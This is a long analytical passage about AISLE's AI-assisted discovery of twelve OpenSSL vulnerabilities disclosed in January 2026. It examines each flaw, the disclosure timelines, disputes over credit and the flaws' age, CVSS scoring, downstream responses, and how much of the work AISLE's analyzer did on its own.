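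In CVE-2026-22795, the misread value is a single byte, so the resulting address can only be between 0 and 255. Most modern operating systems leave that range unused, so the program reliably crashes. CVE-2026-22796 affects programs that verify signed PKCS#7 data. OpenSSL considers its PKCS#7 functions outdated and tells developers to use the CMS ones instead.

CVE-2025-69420 affects programs that check timestamp responses, which are signed statements from a trusted service that certain data existed at a certain time. Few programs use the timestamp protocol. Obenour asked whether the misread data in this flaw or in CVE-2026-22796 could reach an attacker, which would mean the flaws could leak data as well as cause crashes. Mraz did not think so in either case.

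Bob Beck, an OpenSSL developer, fixed all three. The notes on the fixes give some idea of how OpenSSL assigns CVE numbers to errors. In *Verify ASN1 object's types before attempting to access them*, Beck (2026) wrote that the timestamp flaw had been reported in one function but that a second function had the same error. OpenSSL gave both errors a single CVE number.

Beck's *Ensure ASN1 types are checked before use* (2026) fixed the PKCS#12 and PKCS#7 errors together, and each received its own CVE number. The official CVE record for the PKCS#7 flaw, OpenSSL's *ASN1_TYPE Type Confusion in the PKCS7_digest_from_attributes() function* (2026), links to the code change that also fixed the PKCS#12 flaw. Beck's change also added a missing type check to OpenSSL's command-line TLS client, but that omission received no CVE number.

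The total of twelve therefore depends on how OpenSSL divides the errors into vulnerabilities. Counting kinds of mistake would merge the three type confusions into one and give ten. Counting faulty places in the code would give more than twelve. CVE-2025-11187 alone combines two errors, the unchecked key length and the unchecked salt type, and the second is another type confusion.

OpenSSL's way of counting helps users see which entries matter to them, for example if they check timestamps but never open PKCS#12 files. It is less useful as a measure of how many separate discoveries AISLE made, because someone who notices one missing type check can search the rest of the code for others like it. Luigino Camastra of AISLE reported the timestamp flaw on 16 December and the other two together on 8 January. The dates are consistent with such a search, but AISLE has not described how it found the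 flaws.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who maintains related code. BoringSSL's developers, whose library still uses the same structure, checked every use of it after reading the advisory and found no type confusions.

### TLS and QUIC

Only two of the twelve flaws are in the code for live connections, the part of OpenSSL that most people depend on. Both are rated Low.

TLS 1.3 lets computers compress the certificates they send each other. The sender states the certificate's decompressed size so that the recipient can reserve enough memory. OpenSSL lets users limit the size of certificates it accepts, but in CVE-2025-66199 it did not check the stated size against that limit. An attacker could make OpenSSL reserve up to about 22 MiB for a connection that then failed. Many such connections could slow a machine down or exhaust its memory.

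The flaw affects clients that accept compressed certificates and servers that ask their clients for a certificate, which few public websites do. Both sides must also support certificate compression, and OpenSSL must have been built with at least one compression method. Users who could not upgrade immediately could turn the feature off. The BoringSSL project wrote its own code for the feature and says this code checks the size correctly.

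CVE-2025-15468 could crash some programs that use QUIC. At the start of a connection, the client sends a list of numbers identifying the encryption methods it supports. Some programs look up these numbers themselves with an OpenSSL function. If a program did this on a QUIC connection and OpenSSL did not recognise the number, the function used a null pointer and the program crashed. The OpenSSL project thinks that few programs use this function with QUIC.

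### The command-line tool, the line-buffering filter and the OCB mode

CVE-2025-15469 is in "openssl dgst", a command that signs files and verifies signatures. Some signature algorithms, such as Ed25519 and ML-DSA, need the whole message at once, so the tool loads the file into memory, up to a limit of 16 MB. According to the documentation, it should have refused a larger file. Instead, it signed only the first 16 MB and reported success.

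Anyone could then change the rest of the file, and a recipient who verified it with the same command would not notice, because the command also ignored that part when verifying. Programs that verify the file through the library process all of it and reject the signature, so the flaw mainly endangers people who use the command for both signing and verifying.

This flaw was in the command-line tool, not in any of the signature algorithms. It affects Ed25519 and Ed448 as well as ML-DSA, but only ML-DSA is meant to withstand quantum computers. AISLE nevertheless lists the flaw as "affecting post-quantum signature algorithms (ML-DSA)", and gives post-quantum signatures as an example of the range of subsystems in which it found flaws.

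CVE-2025-68160 is in a filter that collects text until it has a complete line, then passes it on. If the next stage accepts only part of the data at a time, long text without line breaks can make the filter write outside its memory. Levitte (2000) created the filter for VMS, an operating system that may store each write as a separate record, which could split a single line of output. OpenSSL's own tools normally use the filter only on VMS. Other programs could use it, but OpenSSL considers an attacker unlikely to control the data.

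CVE-2025-69418 is a flaw in OpenSSL's encryption code for OCB, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages of any length with a cipher that works on 16-byte blocks. On processors with special instructions for encryption, OpenSSL's fast code processed all the complete blocks but did not advance its position in the message. The code for the remaining 1 to 15 bytes therefore processed the beginning of the message again. The last bytes stayed unencrypted and the authentication tag did not cover them, so an attacker could read or alter them without detection.

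The flaw would be serious in a widely used cipher mode, but it affects only programs that call OpenSSL's low-level OCB functions directly with a message whose length is not a multiple of 16 bytes. Hardly any programs do this, because TLS does not use OCB and most developers call OpenSSL's ciphers through a general interface, which passes on complete blocks and leftover bytes separately.

### From report to release

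OpenSSL released all twelve fixes on the same day, a median of 43 days after receiving the reports. It had known about CVE-2025-11187 for 138 days, the flaw in compressed certificates for 80 and the one in the line-buffering filter for 57. Seven reports arrived between 13 and 21 December, including the one on CVE-2025-15467, which came 44 days before the release. The last two arrived on 8 January, 19 days before the release.

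The 138 days are counted from 11 September 2025, when AISLE first reported CVE-2025-11187. That was also 19 days before a security release, but OpenSSL did not include a fix in it, and released version 3.6.0 in October with the flaw still present. AISLE sent a follow-up report on 21 November, which suggests that the first report had not settled the matter. The fix came 67 days after the follow-up. Part of the delay was due to OpenSSL holding fixes for Moderate flaws until a scheduled release.

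The two January reports had a short wait partly because Beck was already working on the timestamp flaw, which needed the same kind of repair, and partly because a release was due soon. That wait is therefore weak evidence of how fast OpenSSL usually handles reports.

The January release did not contain all of AISLE's remaining findings, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reported that it did. AISLE reported another flaw on 6 January, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, but OpenSSL did not publish it until April.

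### Did AISLE find all twelve?

AISLE's headline for the release was "12 out of 12", which is correct as a statement about who reported the flaws. OpenSSL names at least one AISLE researcher in every entry. Stanislav Fort appears in eight, twice with Petr Šimeček and once with Tomas Dulka, and Luigino Camastra appears in the other four.

But Hamza, of a company called Metadust, also reported CVE-2025-11187. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the index for that branch, lists Fort, Šimeček and Hamza as the finders. According to the advisory, Hamza reported the flaw independently on 14 October 2025, 33 days after AISLE's first report and 38 days before its follow-up.

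The order of the reports matters because the vulnerability consists of two errors, and OpenSSL does not say which errors each report described. If AISLE's first report covered both, AISLE reported both first. If one appeared only in the November follow-up, Hamza may have reported it before AISLE did. Either way, a second person found the flaw within about a month of AISLE, while it was still secret and unfixed. Others could have found it too, including people who would not have told OpenSSL.

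AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, posted on the day of the release, mentions Hamza's report and the 33 days, and jokingly congratulates Hamza on "representing humanity". The joke assumes that Hamza worked without AI, but OpenSSL does not record how Hamza found the flaw. AISLE's main announcement does not mention Hamza.

The company's wording became stronger over time. In February, Fort's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* credited AISLE's system with the "original discovery" of all twelve. OpenSSL's records can show who reported a flaw first, but not whether someone else already knew about it and hadn't disclosed it. This applies to any researcher, but there is a more specific reason for doubt about the type confusions.

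In the note on the PKCS#12 and PKCS#7 repairs, Beck wrote that LibreSSL had already fixed some of the errors and that a scan for the same pattern had found others. LibreSSL is a library derived from OpenSSL's code and maintained by the developers of the OpenBSD operating system. Beck did not say in the note who ran the scan, which errors it found, or when LibreSSL made its fix.

Beck's change is dated 7 January 2026, one day before AISLE reported the two flaws that the change repairs. This is probably because Beck began with the timestamp flaw, which AISLE had reported in December, and later expanded the work and split it in two. The timestamp repair has the same date and time, down to the second, and Git, the system that stores OpenSSL's code, normally keeps the original date when a developer revises a change.

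The LibreSSL fix probably did not cover CVE-2026-22795, because OpenBSD repaired that flaw in LibreSSL on 27 January and credited Camastra's report. It is less certain whether the fix covered CVE-2026-22796. LibreSSL's developers or whoever ran the scan may have come across that flaw before AISLE reported it, although OpenSSL credits only Camastra.

AISLE's claim to have reported all twelve is therefore true. It also claims to have discovered all twelve first, which is probably true for most of them, but OpenSSL's records do not establish whether it is true for CVE-2026-22796 or for both halves of CVE-2025-11187.

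### Which of the flaws are decades old

In its announcement, AISLE says that some of the flaws had been in OpenSSL for decades and mentions "issues dating back to 1998", without saying which. In a post published the same day, the company dates three of the twelve to between 1998 and 2000 and says that one of them, CVE-2026-22796, is older than OpenSSL. According to AISLE, that flaw came from SSLeay, the library Eric Young wrote in the 1990s that OpenSSL grew out of.

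OpenSSL does not date the flaws, but it lists the affected versions, which gives a minimum age. Three of the twelve (CVE-2025-68160, CVE-2025-69421 and CVE-2026-22796) affect every branch that OpenSSL examined, back to 1.0.2, which was first released in 2015. These are almost certainly AISLE's three. Older versions may have the same flaws, but OpenSSL no longer analyses them.

A flaw cannot be older than the code that contains it, so the code's history gives a maximum age. Levitte created the line-buffering filter on 20 September 2000, so CVE-2025-68160 dates from then at the earliest. OpenSSL's history of the PKCS#12 decryption code begins on 28 March 1999, when Stephen Henson added a large group of files. Henson seems to have brought them over from a separate program, so the code for CVE-2025-69421 may be slightly older. An early copy of *pk7_doit.c*, the file that contained CVE-2026-22796,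 has a copyright notice by Young for the years 1995 to 1998.

These dates match AISLE's range of 1998 to 2000 well. They do not quite prove the claim, since someone could have introduced an error into an old file at any time before 2015. BoringSSL, which Google split off from OpenSSL in 2014, provides further support for two of the three. The BoringSSL project says it removed the code affected by CVE-2025-68160 and CVE-2025-69421 at the time of the split, so that code existed by then.

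On CVE-2026-22796, however, BoringSSL contradicts AISLE, saying that the flaw appeared after BoringSSL split from OpenSSL. That would make it at most about eleven years old. This is hard to reconcile with OpenSSL's list of affected versions, which includes every version of 1.0.2, because the mistake would have had to enter the code in the few months between the split and the first 1.0.2 release. BoringSSL also says that it deleted the whole module in 2014, so its developers had little reason to investigate the date carefully. AISLE's account is more plausible.

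CVE-2026-22795 may be a fourth old flaw. OpenSSL says the flaw does not affect branch 1.0.2, but BoringSSL says it removed the affected code in 2014, and LibreSSL, which split off from OpenSSL that year, also had the flaw. However, LibreSSL could have copied the faulty code later.

The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-15467, is much younger. OpenSSL lists versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 as unaffected, so its advisory does not support a date in the 1990s. *Add CMS AuthEnvelopedData with AES-GCM support* (Zelenka, 2020) added the feature containing the flaw to the development code in September 2020, and OpenSSL's *Update CHANGES with info about AuthEnvelopedData addition* lists that feature as new in version 3.0. The flaw was therefore at most a little over five years old when Fort reported it. Two other developers, Shane Lontis and Mraz, had reviewed Zelenka's change before OpenSSL accepted it.

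CVE-2025-11187, the only one rated Moderate, is even newer. OpenSSL introduced it with PBMAC1 in version 3.4, released in October 2024, less than a year before AISLE's first report. The flaw in the signing command first appeared in version 3.5, released in April 2025.

The decades-old flaws are all rated Low, and the two flaws with higher ratings are in fairly recent features. Infosecurity Magazine's article mentions both the flaws from 1998 and the possible remote code execution, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a severe vulnerability had existed for a quarter of a century. The old flaws are evidence that a minor error can survive for decades in code that few programs use. CVE-2025-15467 went unreported for about five years, which suggests that dangerous errors can also get past review.

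## How serious the fifteen vulnerabilities were

OpenSSL rated none of the fifteen vulnerabilities Critical, one High, three Moderate and eleven Low. The High one is CVE-2025-15467, the unchecked length in CMS messages. The Moderate ones are CVE-2025-9230 in password-protected CMS messages, CVE-2025-9231 in SM2 signatures and CVE-2025-11187 in PKCS#12 files.

Since June 2026, OpenSSL has advised users to install fixes for High and Critical flaws as soon as possible, and to schedule other fixes "without undue haste". By that standard, only one of the fifteen vulnerabilities required an urgent update.

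Some of the ratings were borderline. Datadog Security Labs noted that CVE-2025-69419, which lets an attacker write one zero byte in the wrong place, was rated Medium before publication and Low afterwards. Datadog had looked into the flaw because of the earlier rating, and thought it unlikely to let an attacker run code.

### Effect, conditions and use

A flaw's seriousness depends on the worst an attacker could do with it, how likely it is that the necessary conditions hold, and how much software runs the affected code. These can point in different directions, as five of AISLE's findings show:

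| Vulnerability | Worst effect | Conditions | Use of the affected code | OpenSSL's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | Remote code execution | A program opens CMS messages from strangers | Encrypted email and some login systems | High |
| CVE-2025-11187 | Code execution | A program accepts PKCS#12 files from strangers | Common file format, but only recent branches | Moderate |
| CVE-2025-9231 | Theft of a private key | Precise timing of signatures on a 64-bit ARM processor | Few servers | Moderate |
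| CVE-2025-69418 | Up to 15 bytes left unencrypted | A program calls low-level OCB functions directly | Hardly any programs | Low |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Exhausted memory | Both sides support compressed certificates | TLS 1.3, which is very common | Low |

The OCB flaw has the worse effect, but the flaw in compressed certificates is in far more widely used code. OpenSSL gave both the same rating. A headline that mentions "remote code execution" covers only the worst effect, not the conditions it requires or the number of programs at risk.

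### How a CVSS score works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains it, divides the inputs to the score into three groups. The base group covers properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and for all users. The temporal group covers properties that change over time, such as whether working attack code exists, and the environmental group covers a particular user's circumstances. Published scores normally use only the base group.

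In version 3.1, the base score has eight inputs. A scorer picks a level for each, such as "low" or "high", and each level has a fixed number. One input, called scope, records whether an attack can do damage beyond the component that contains the flaw. It cannot in the cases below, so the formulas, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out, take their simpler form:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

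Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (an attacker changes data) and availability (the program stops working). The other four describe the attack. These are the inputs for CVE-2025-15467:

| Input | Level | Number |
|---|---|---|
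| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, or required | 0.85, or 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | High | 0.56 each |

The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. If the attack needs no user action, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a user has to do something, such as open a message, the last factor becomes 0.62 and exploitability falls to about 2.84. The sum is then 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

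That one choice determines whether CVSS labels the flaw "High" (7.0 to 8.9) or "Critical" (9.0 and above). Either choice is defensible for a library. An email gateway that decrypts incoming messages automatically needs no user action, whereas a mail program on a laptop may not process a message until the user opens it.

### Who gave CVE-2025-15467 its scores

Red Hat and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) both published a severity score of 9.8 for CVE-2025-15467. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* lists it as the company's own score. CISA adds its scores to public CVE records. AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-15467 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), a copy of the data from late February, lists the inputs for 9.8 under CISA's identifier.

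CISA later lowered its score from 9.8 to 8.8. The change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) shows the change on 19 March 2026, and the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), now has CISA's 8.8 with user interaction "required". CISA gave no reason there for the change.

Fort, however, attributed the 9.8 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and called it "an extremely rare severity rating for such projects", in a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). The score was real, but another organisation had assigned it. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which displays other organisations' scores next to any of its own. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-15467* shows that NIST analysed the flaw on 2 February without adding a score, and Red Hat's page lists NVD's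 score as not available. By April, Fort was quoting a score of 8.8 instead.

### A vulnerability rated both Low and 9.1

The gap between OpenSSL's ratings and CVSS scores is wider for CVE-2026-28386, which AISLE also reported but which is not one of the fifteen. OpenSSL rated this flaw Low and fixed it in April 2026. Fort wrote that NVD had scored it 9.1, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026) lists 9.1 as CISA's score and 7.5 as NVD's. Red Hat rated it Moderate.

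One flaw, rated Low, is in a fast version of the AES-CFB encryption method, where OpenSSL may read up to 15 bytes past the end of its input. The program crashes only if the input ends exactly where a block of accessible memory ends. The flaw affects only branch 3.6 on processors with certain recent instructions, and TLS does not use AES-CFB. The rating fits OpenSSL's definition of Low, which includes attacks that need several unlikely conditions at once.

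CVSS scorers must assume the vulnerable configuration is already in place, so the base score leaves out how rare the processor is and how few programs use AES-CFB. A remote attack that crashes a program without leaking or changing data gets an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Adding the same 3.89 for exploitability gives NVD's score of 7.5.

CISA reached 9.1 by also setting the loss of confidentiality to "high", which raises the impact to about 5.18 and the sum to 9.06. That setting conflicts with OpenSSL's description, which rules out any leak because the extra bytes never reach the program's output. CISA may have chosen "high" because out-of-bounds reads often leak data.

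Even 7.5 may be too high. CVSS lets scorers set attack complexity to "high" when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The input's position in memory could be such a condition, which would lower the score to 5.9. NVD's 7.5 and OpenSSL's Low can both be reasonable, since NVD's score measures the flaw where it applies and OpenSSL's rating also considers how often that is. The 9.1 score is poor evidence that OpenSSL underrated the flaw.

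### What users of the library concluded

Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, includes its own copy of OpenSSL. The project's *OpenSSL Security Advisory Assessment, January 2026* (2026) concluded that three of the twelve January vulnerabilities affected Node.js: CVE-2025-11187, CVE-2025-69421 and CVE-2026-22795. All three concern PKCS#12 files, which Node.js users normally create themselves or get from a trusted source. The project therefore put the fixes in its regular releases instead of a special one.

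The other nine, including the only one rated High, did not affect Node.js. Node.js never uses the functions or features involved in six of them. It avoids the OCB flaw because it uses OCB only through OpenSSL's general interface, and the certificate compression flaw because it builds the library without that feature. The last flaw is in OpenSSL's command-line tool.

Other programs would get a different result. An email gateway that decrypts messages has to use CMS, so CVE-2025-15467 could matter more to its operator than the other eleven together. Red Hat also cites Kerberos, a network login system that uses CMS when people log in with certificates through a plug-in called PKINIT.

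Linux distributors treated CVE-2025-15467 as urgent. Red Hat rated it "Important", the second-highest of its four levels, and said no suitable workaround was available. Ubuntu published a security notice with fixes on 27 January, the day OpenSSL announced the flaw (Ubuntu, *CVE-2025-15467*, 2026). Debian issued a security update for its two newer releases and lists an older one, bullseye, as unaffected because its version of OpenSSL predates the faulty code (Debian, *CVE-2025-15467*). Chainguard, which supplies software packages for cloud systems, had a fix by 29 January.

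The work continued for months in products that include OpenSSL. Chainguard's *CGA-8f29-c4cw-qq97* (2026) links to 26 Red Hat advisories for this vulnerability. NVD's record also lists affected Siemens products, including industrial network equipment and building management software.

#### Evidence of attacks

These records show no sign that anyone has used CVE-2025-15467 in a real attack. OpenCVE's data from June 2026 show that it was not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. OpenCVE also listed an EPSS score of 2.9%, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit the vulnerability within the next 30 days.

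Attack code exists. In January CISA recorded exploitation as "none", but in March it changed this to "poc", for proof of concept, and linked to a public example. Fort had written in February that people had quickly developed exploits online. However, a proof of concept may only crash a test program, and it is unclear from CISA's label or Fort's remark whether any of these exploits can run an attacker's code.

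The flaw's absence from the catalogue suggests that it was not widely attacked, because CISA would probably have noticed widespread attacks on a flaw that so many organisations were tracking. Smaller attacks could have gone unnoticed, since an operator whose mail server crashes may restart it without looking for the cause.

### Whether an attacker could really run code

Everyone agrees that CVE-2025-15467 can crash a program, but they disagree about how likely it is that an attacker could also take control of it.

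OpenSSL considered remote code execution possible and called the ability to write to the stack "a severe risk". The security company JFrog took a similar view the day after the release. In *Potentially Critical RCE Vulnerability in OpenSSL*, Ouzan (2026) thought NVD might rate the flaw Critical. The flaw is concerning mainly because the attacker needs no key or password and controls both the length and the content of what OpenSSL writes. AISLE was more restrained in its January announcement and mentioned remote code execution only "under specific conditions".

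In a note on the flaw, Marc Deslauriers of Ubuntu's security team acknowledged OpenSSL's High rating but concluded that on Ubuntu, the compiler's protections would reduce the attack to denial of service. Red Hat, which also builds OpenSSL with stack protections, said more cautiously that they "mitigate the risk" of code execution. These protections usually place a secret value on the stack next to the return address. If the value has changed by the time the function finishes, the program stops instead of continuing at an address the attacker may have chosen.

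Datadog took a middle position. It considered a crash the most realistic outcome and reliable code execution difficult, because modern systems combine several defences. But OpenSSL distributes source code, and whoever compiles it decides which defences to include. Datadog warned that embedded systems and security appliances may lack some of them.

Much of the disagreement therefore arises because OpenSSL has to rate its source code for everyone who might build it, while Ubuntu can judge the copy it ships. On an up-to-date Ubuntu or Red Hat server, a crash is much more likely than code execution. An attacker might still get past the protections by combining this flaw with another that reveals the secret value, but none of these assessments describes anyone running code on a protected system. On a device built without the protections, OpenSSL's warning applies in full.

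CVSS can distinguish a flaw that can only crash a program from a more serious one, but the published scores do not. If this flaw could only crash a program, confidentiality and integrity impact would both be rated "none", and the score would be 7.5 without user interaction or 6.5 with it. Red Hat published 9.8 while describing protections that make the worst effects less likely, and Ubuntu's page lists 8.8 near a note that the only expected effect is denial of service.

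Commenting on Kulveit (2025), *AISLE discovered three new OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, a user called lc argued that modern compiler protections would stop an attacker from using the two September memory errors on their own to run code or read data. The user added that attackers sometimes combine such errors into something more dangerous.

### AISLE's case for the minor findings

Eleven of the fifteen vulnerabilities were rated Low, so one could object that most of AISLE's findings hardly matter. AISLE has replied in part that even a Low vulnerability is a real security problem in software as widely used as OpenSSL, citing industry estimates that the library encrypts at least two thirds of internet traffic.

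A vulnerability can matter even if few machines meet the conditions for an attack. If 100 million machines had a copy of OpenSSL and only one in 100,000 met those conditions, 1,000 machines would still be exposed. OpenSSL's maintainers cannot know what all those machines do, and an unusual program may belong to a hospital or a bank. Fixing the code in OpenSSL also takes far less work than finding every program that might use it.

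But a program can include OpenSSL without running a particular function. The figure for internet traffic refers to TLS, and only two of the twelve January flaws are in the code for live TLS or QUIC connections. Node.js is very widely used, yet nine of the twelve did not affect it. Wide use matters most for CVE-2025-15467, where the affected code handles email from strangers. It matters very little for the OCB flaw, because OpenSSL's popularity doesn't make programs more likely to call the faulty functions.

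AISLE also argues that any CVE from OpenSSL is hard to get, because the maintainers reject many reports or fix them as ordinary bugs. The commenter lc gives this some support, since lc's company, which has its own scanner, had reported several similar memory errors to OpenSSL and lc was not sure that any had received a CVE number. But a flaw can be very hard to find and still do little harm, so the eleven Low findings are better evidence of the analyzer's ability to find flaws than of danger to OpenSSL's users.

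## What "autonomous" means in AISLE's account

AISLE calls its analyzer autonomous, but says that people choose the targets and check the results. The more of the work the company's researchers did, the less the fifteen vulnerabilities show about the analyzer. OpenSSL's advisories don't record how flaws were found, so nearly everything known about who did what comes from AISLE.

### AISLE's statements, from October 2025 to September 2026

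When AISLE introduced itself on 16 October 2025, it promised customers that people would review and approve every repair. Two weeks later, in an account of the September vulnerabilities, Fort wrote that an "autonomous system" had found the three flaws systematically, not by luck. It had detected the CMS error by analysing how the code uses memory and in what order its steps run. Fort did not mention researchers taking part in the search or checking its results.

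AISLE's accounts of the January release divide the credit differently. In the headline of its press release, AISLE credited "AISLE Researchers" who used AI. In the same release, Fort said that AI had discovered all twelve vulnerabilities, that the research team had validated them, and that AI can "augment human expertise". In a technical post, AISLE credited all twelve to its "autonomous analyzer", but added that the OpenSSL maintainers' knowledge of the code was essential for confirming the findings and developing sound fixes.

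The third text, on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the most specific. In it, AISLE listed the system's tasks as scanning, analysis, triage (sorting real flaws from false alarms), building an exploit if one is needed and possible, writing a patch and verifying it. People choose the targets and oversee and improve the system, but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery". For prominent projects, people also review the fixes and reports. AISLE said this review rarely changes anything.

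In a February 2026 essay, Fort proposed some questions to ask about any such system, including whether it handles everything from discovery to a verified patch or people still do the hard parts. Fort implies that AISLE's system handles all of it, but does not break down the work on any particular flaw. That month AISLE outlined how its agents, programs in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, deal with a vulnerability that is already public. They collect information about attacks, check whether a customer's program ever reaches the faulty code, and test a patch. This process repairs known flaws and does not search for new ones.

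Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published in April, gives the fullest description of the search. It divides the work into choosing which functions to examine in a large body of code, finding their flaws, triage, and writing a patch, with building an exploit as an optional step. It also summarises Anthropic's published method for its Mythos model, which ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, lets the model form and test ideas about them, detects crashes with a memory checker, and then validates the results. Fort called this method "very close" to what AISLE and others had built, and the comparison is the nearest thing to a step-by-step account of AISLE's analyzer. On 24 April, Fort added that AISLE's system combines several AI models and handles discovery, triage and patching "as a single loop".

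In AISLE's usage, a system can be autonomous while people supervise it. In a June post about an industry award, the company wrote that its findings "autonomously move toward resolution under the supervision of a human in the loop". In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, also from June, Fort compared the search to finding lost keys in an enormous building. AISLE's system does the equivalent of sending a hundred competent people to check every room at once, rather than hiring a genius to guess the right one.

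By September AISLE had added another method to the product. According to the company's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, the AI works out how someone might attack a customer's code, picks the parts worth testing, and runs them on generated input to confirm suspected vulnerabilities.

These later descriptions may not apply to the OpenSSL work. A commenter on LessWrong asked about formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has or lacks some property. Fort replied that AISLE had used none to find the twelve January vulnerabilities but had added some since, and explained that the results reflected the system as of about mid-autumn 2025. AISLE's statements up to January 2026 also do not mention testing on generated input.

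### How the analyzer differs from older tools

The analyzer relies on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models can read source code and reason about it in words. Developers had already searched OpenSSL for years with two older kinds of automated tool.

Fuzzing means running a program on large amounts of generated input and watching for failures. Someone first writes a harness, a small program that passes the input to the part under test. A fuzzer needs no information about what the code is for, and when it causes a crash, the developer has an input that reproduces the problem. But it tests only the code that its inputs reach, and it normally detects only failures that a machine can recognise, such as a crash or a forbidden memory access.

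Rule-based static analysis examines source code without running it and reports code that matches patterns defined as dangerous. It can cover code that tests never reach. However, its rules contain little about what a particular program is supposed to do, so it raises many false alarms. AISLE's product page *Autonomous Vulnerability Remediation* says, without giving a source, that false alarms make up about 90% of what older tools report.

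A language model can also use names, comments and documentation to compare what the code does with what its programmers seem to have intended. AISLE's product page gives the example of a payment program that checks whether an account has enough money and then withdraws it in a separate step. If two requests arrive together, both can pass the check before either withdrawal, and the account goes below zero. Each line is harmless on its own, but the program's logic is wrong in a way that depends on timing. AISLE says traditional static analysis struggles with both logic and timing errors.

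The argument fits three of the fifteen OpenSSL vulnerabilities well: the SM2 timing leak, the command-line tool's partial signatures and the unencrypted bytes in OCB mode. None of them causes a crash, so an ordinary fuzzer would have missed all three.

But eleven of the fifteen are memory errors or crashes, which fuzzers are good at detecting. Fort pointed out that OpenSSL had been fuzzed for millions of processor-hours. The most likely explanation for the missed bugs is that no test had reached the faulty code with the right kind of data, since much of that code handles rare formats and options. In those cases, the analyzer's advantage may have come less from analyzing logic than from being able to read code that had no good fuzzing harness.

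On Schneier's blog, a reader named TimH thought the AI was checking exhaustively for known kinds of flaw. Another reader, Clive Robinson, replied that random fuzzing can find kinds that nobody has described before. The OpenSSL findings are closer to TimH's view, because missing length checks, null pointers and type confusions are all familiar mistakes.

Snapshot, AISLE's product for customers' own machines, now combines AI-guided fuzzing with AI analysis of the source code, according to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day*. AISLE said in its September guide that the system writes the harness and the first inputs itself, work that used to be too laborious for most teams. A crash then confirms the finding.

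### Who does what at each stage

| Stage | What AISLE attributes to the analyzer | What AISLE attributes to people | What AISLE has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Picking functions to examine | Choosing the project | Whether researchers directed it to particular files or kinds of flaw |
| Proposing a flaw | All of it | Nothing | How many candidates it proposed in OpenSSL |
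| Confirming that the flaw is real | Triage, sometimes with an exploit | Validating all twelve January findings | How many candidates researchers rejected |
| Judging severity | Assessing severity and how easily someone could exploit the flaw | Nothing specific | The analyzer's own ratings of the fifteen |
| Writing a fix | Writing and testing a patch | Reviewing it | How much researchers edited |
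| Reporting and answering the maintainers | Nothing specific | Reviewing reports and corresponding with maintainers | Who drafted the reports and replies |

#### Choosing where to look

AISLE's statement that people choose targets clearly covers the choice of OpenSSL, which the company picked because vulnerabilities are hard to find there. The statement leaves open whether the analyzer worked through all of OpenSSL's code by itself or a researcher sent it back to areas that looked promising.

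AISLE described one such decision in a post on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to the post, AISLE's staff noticed a problem the analyzer had flagged in the code that connects curl to another library, wolfSSH. They decided to run the analyzer on wolfSSH itself and found two more vulnerabilities.

Something similar may have happened with OpenSSL's three type confusions. If it did, AISLE has not said whether the analyzer or a researcher decided to look for more of them.

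#### Confirming a finding

AISLE said that researchers validated all twelve findings, but also that manual review rarely changes anything. These remarks seem hard to reconcile, but they may refer to different checks. Validation decides whether a candidate is a real flaw, while manual review covers fixes and reports, which exist only for candidates that have already passed validation. Both remarks could therefore be true even if researchers rejected many false alarms.

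Fort wrote that AISLE reported the September flaws within hours of finding them. Fort described the January results as reflecting the system as it was in mid-autumn, but ten of the twelve reports reached OpenSSL in December or January. AISLE may have been running a version of the analyzer that was some weeks old, or the findings may have waited for weeks, perhaps while researchers checked them.

Confirming the SM2 leak required timing measurements, and OpenSSL does not say who made them. AISLE has not claimed that the analyzer planned and ran the timing tests itself, which would show more autonomy than spotting a missing length check.

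It is also unclear how often the analyzer builds exploits to confirm the flaws it finds. AISLE included exploit-building in its January list of tasks, but Fort wrote in June that AISLE "doesn't chain vulnerabilities into working exploits". Both statements can be true if the system triggers single flaws to show that they are real but does not combine several into a complete attack.

#### Severity, fixes and reports

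TechRadar's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers mass of OpenSSL vulnerabilities* mentions that AISLE's tools gave potential threats priority scores, but AISLE has not published those scores for OpenSSL. Publishing them would let anyone test how well the analyzer ranks threats by comparing the scores with the ratings the maintainers later chose.

AISLE says its system also wrote several of the fixes that OpenSSL adopted. The company sent the maintainers reports with steps to reproduce each flaw, an analysis of the cause and a proposed patch. The statement that people review "disclosures" suggests that the system drafts at least part of these reports, though AISLE does not say so directly.

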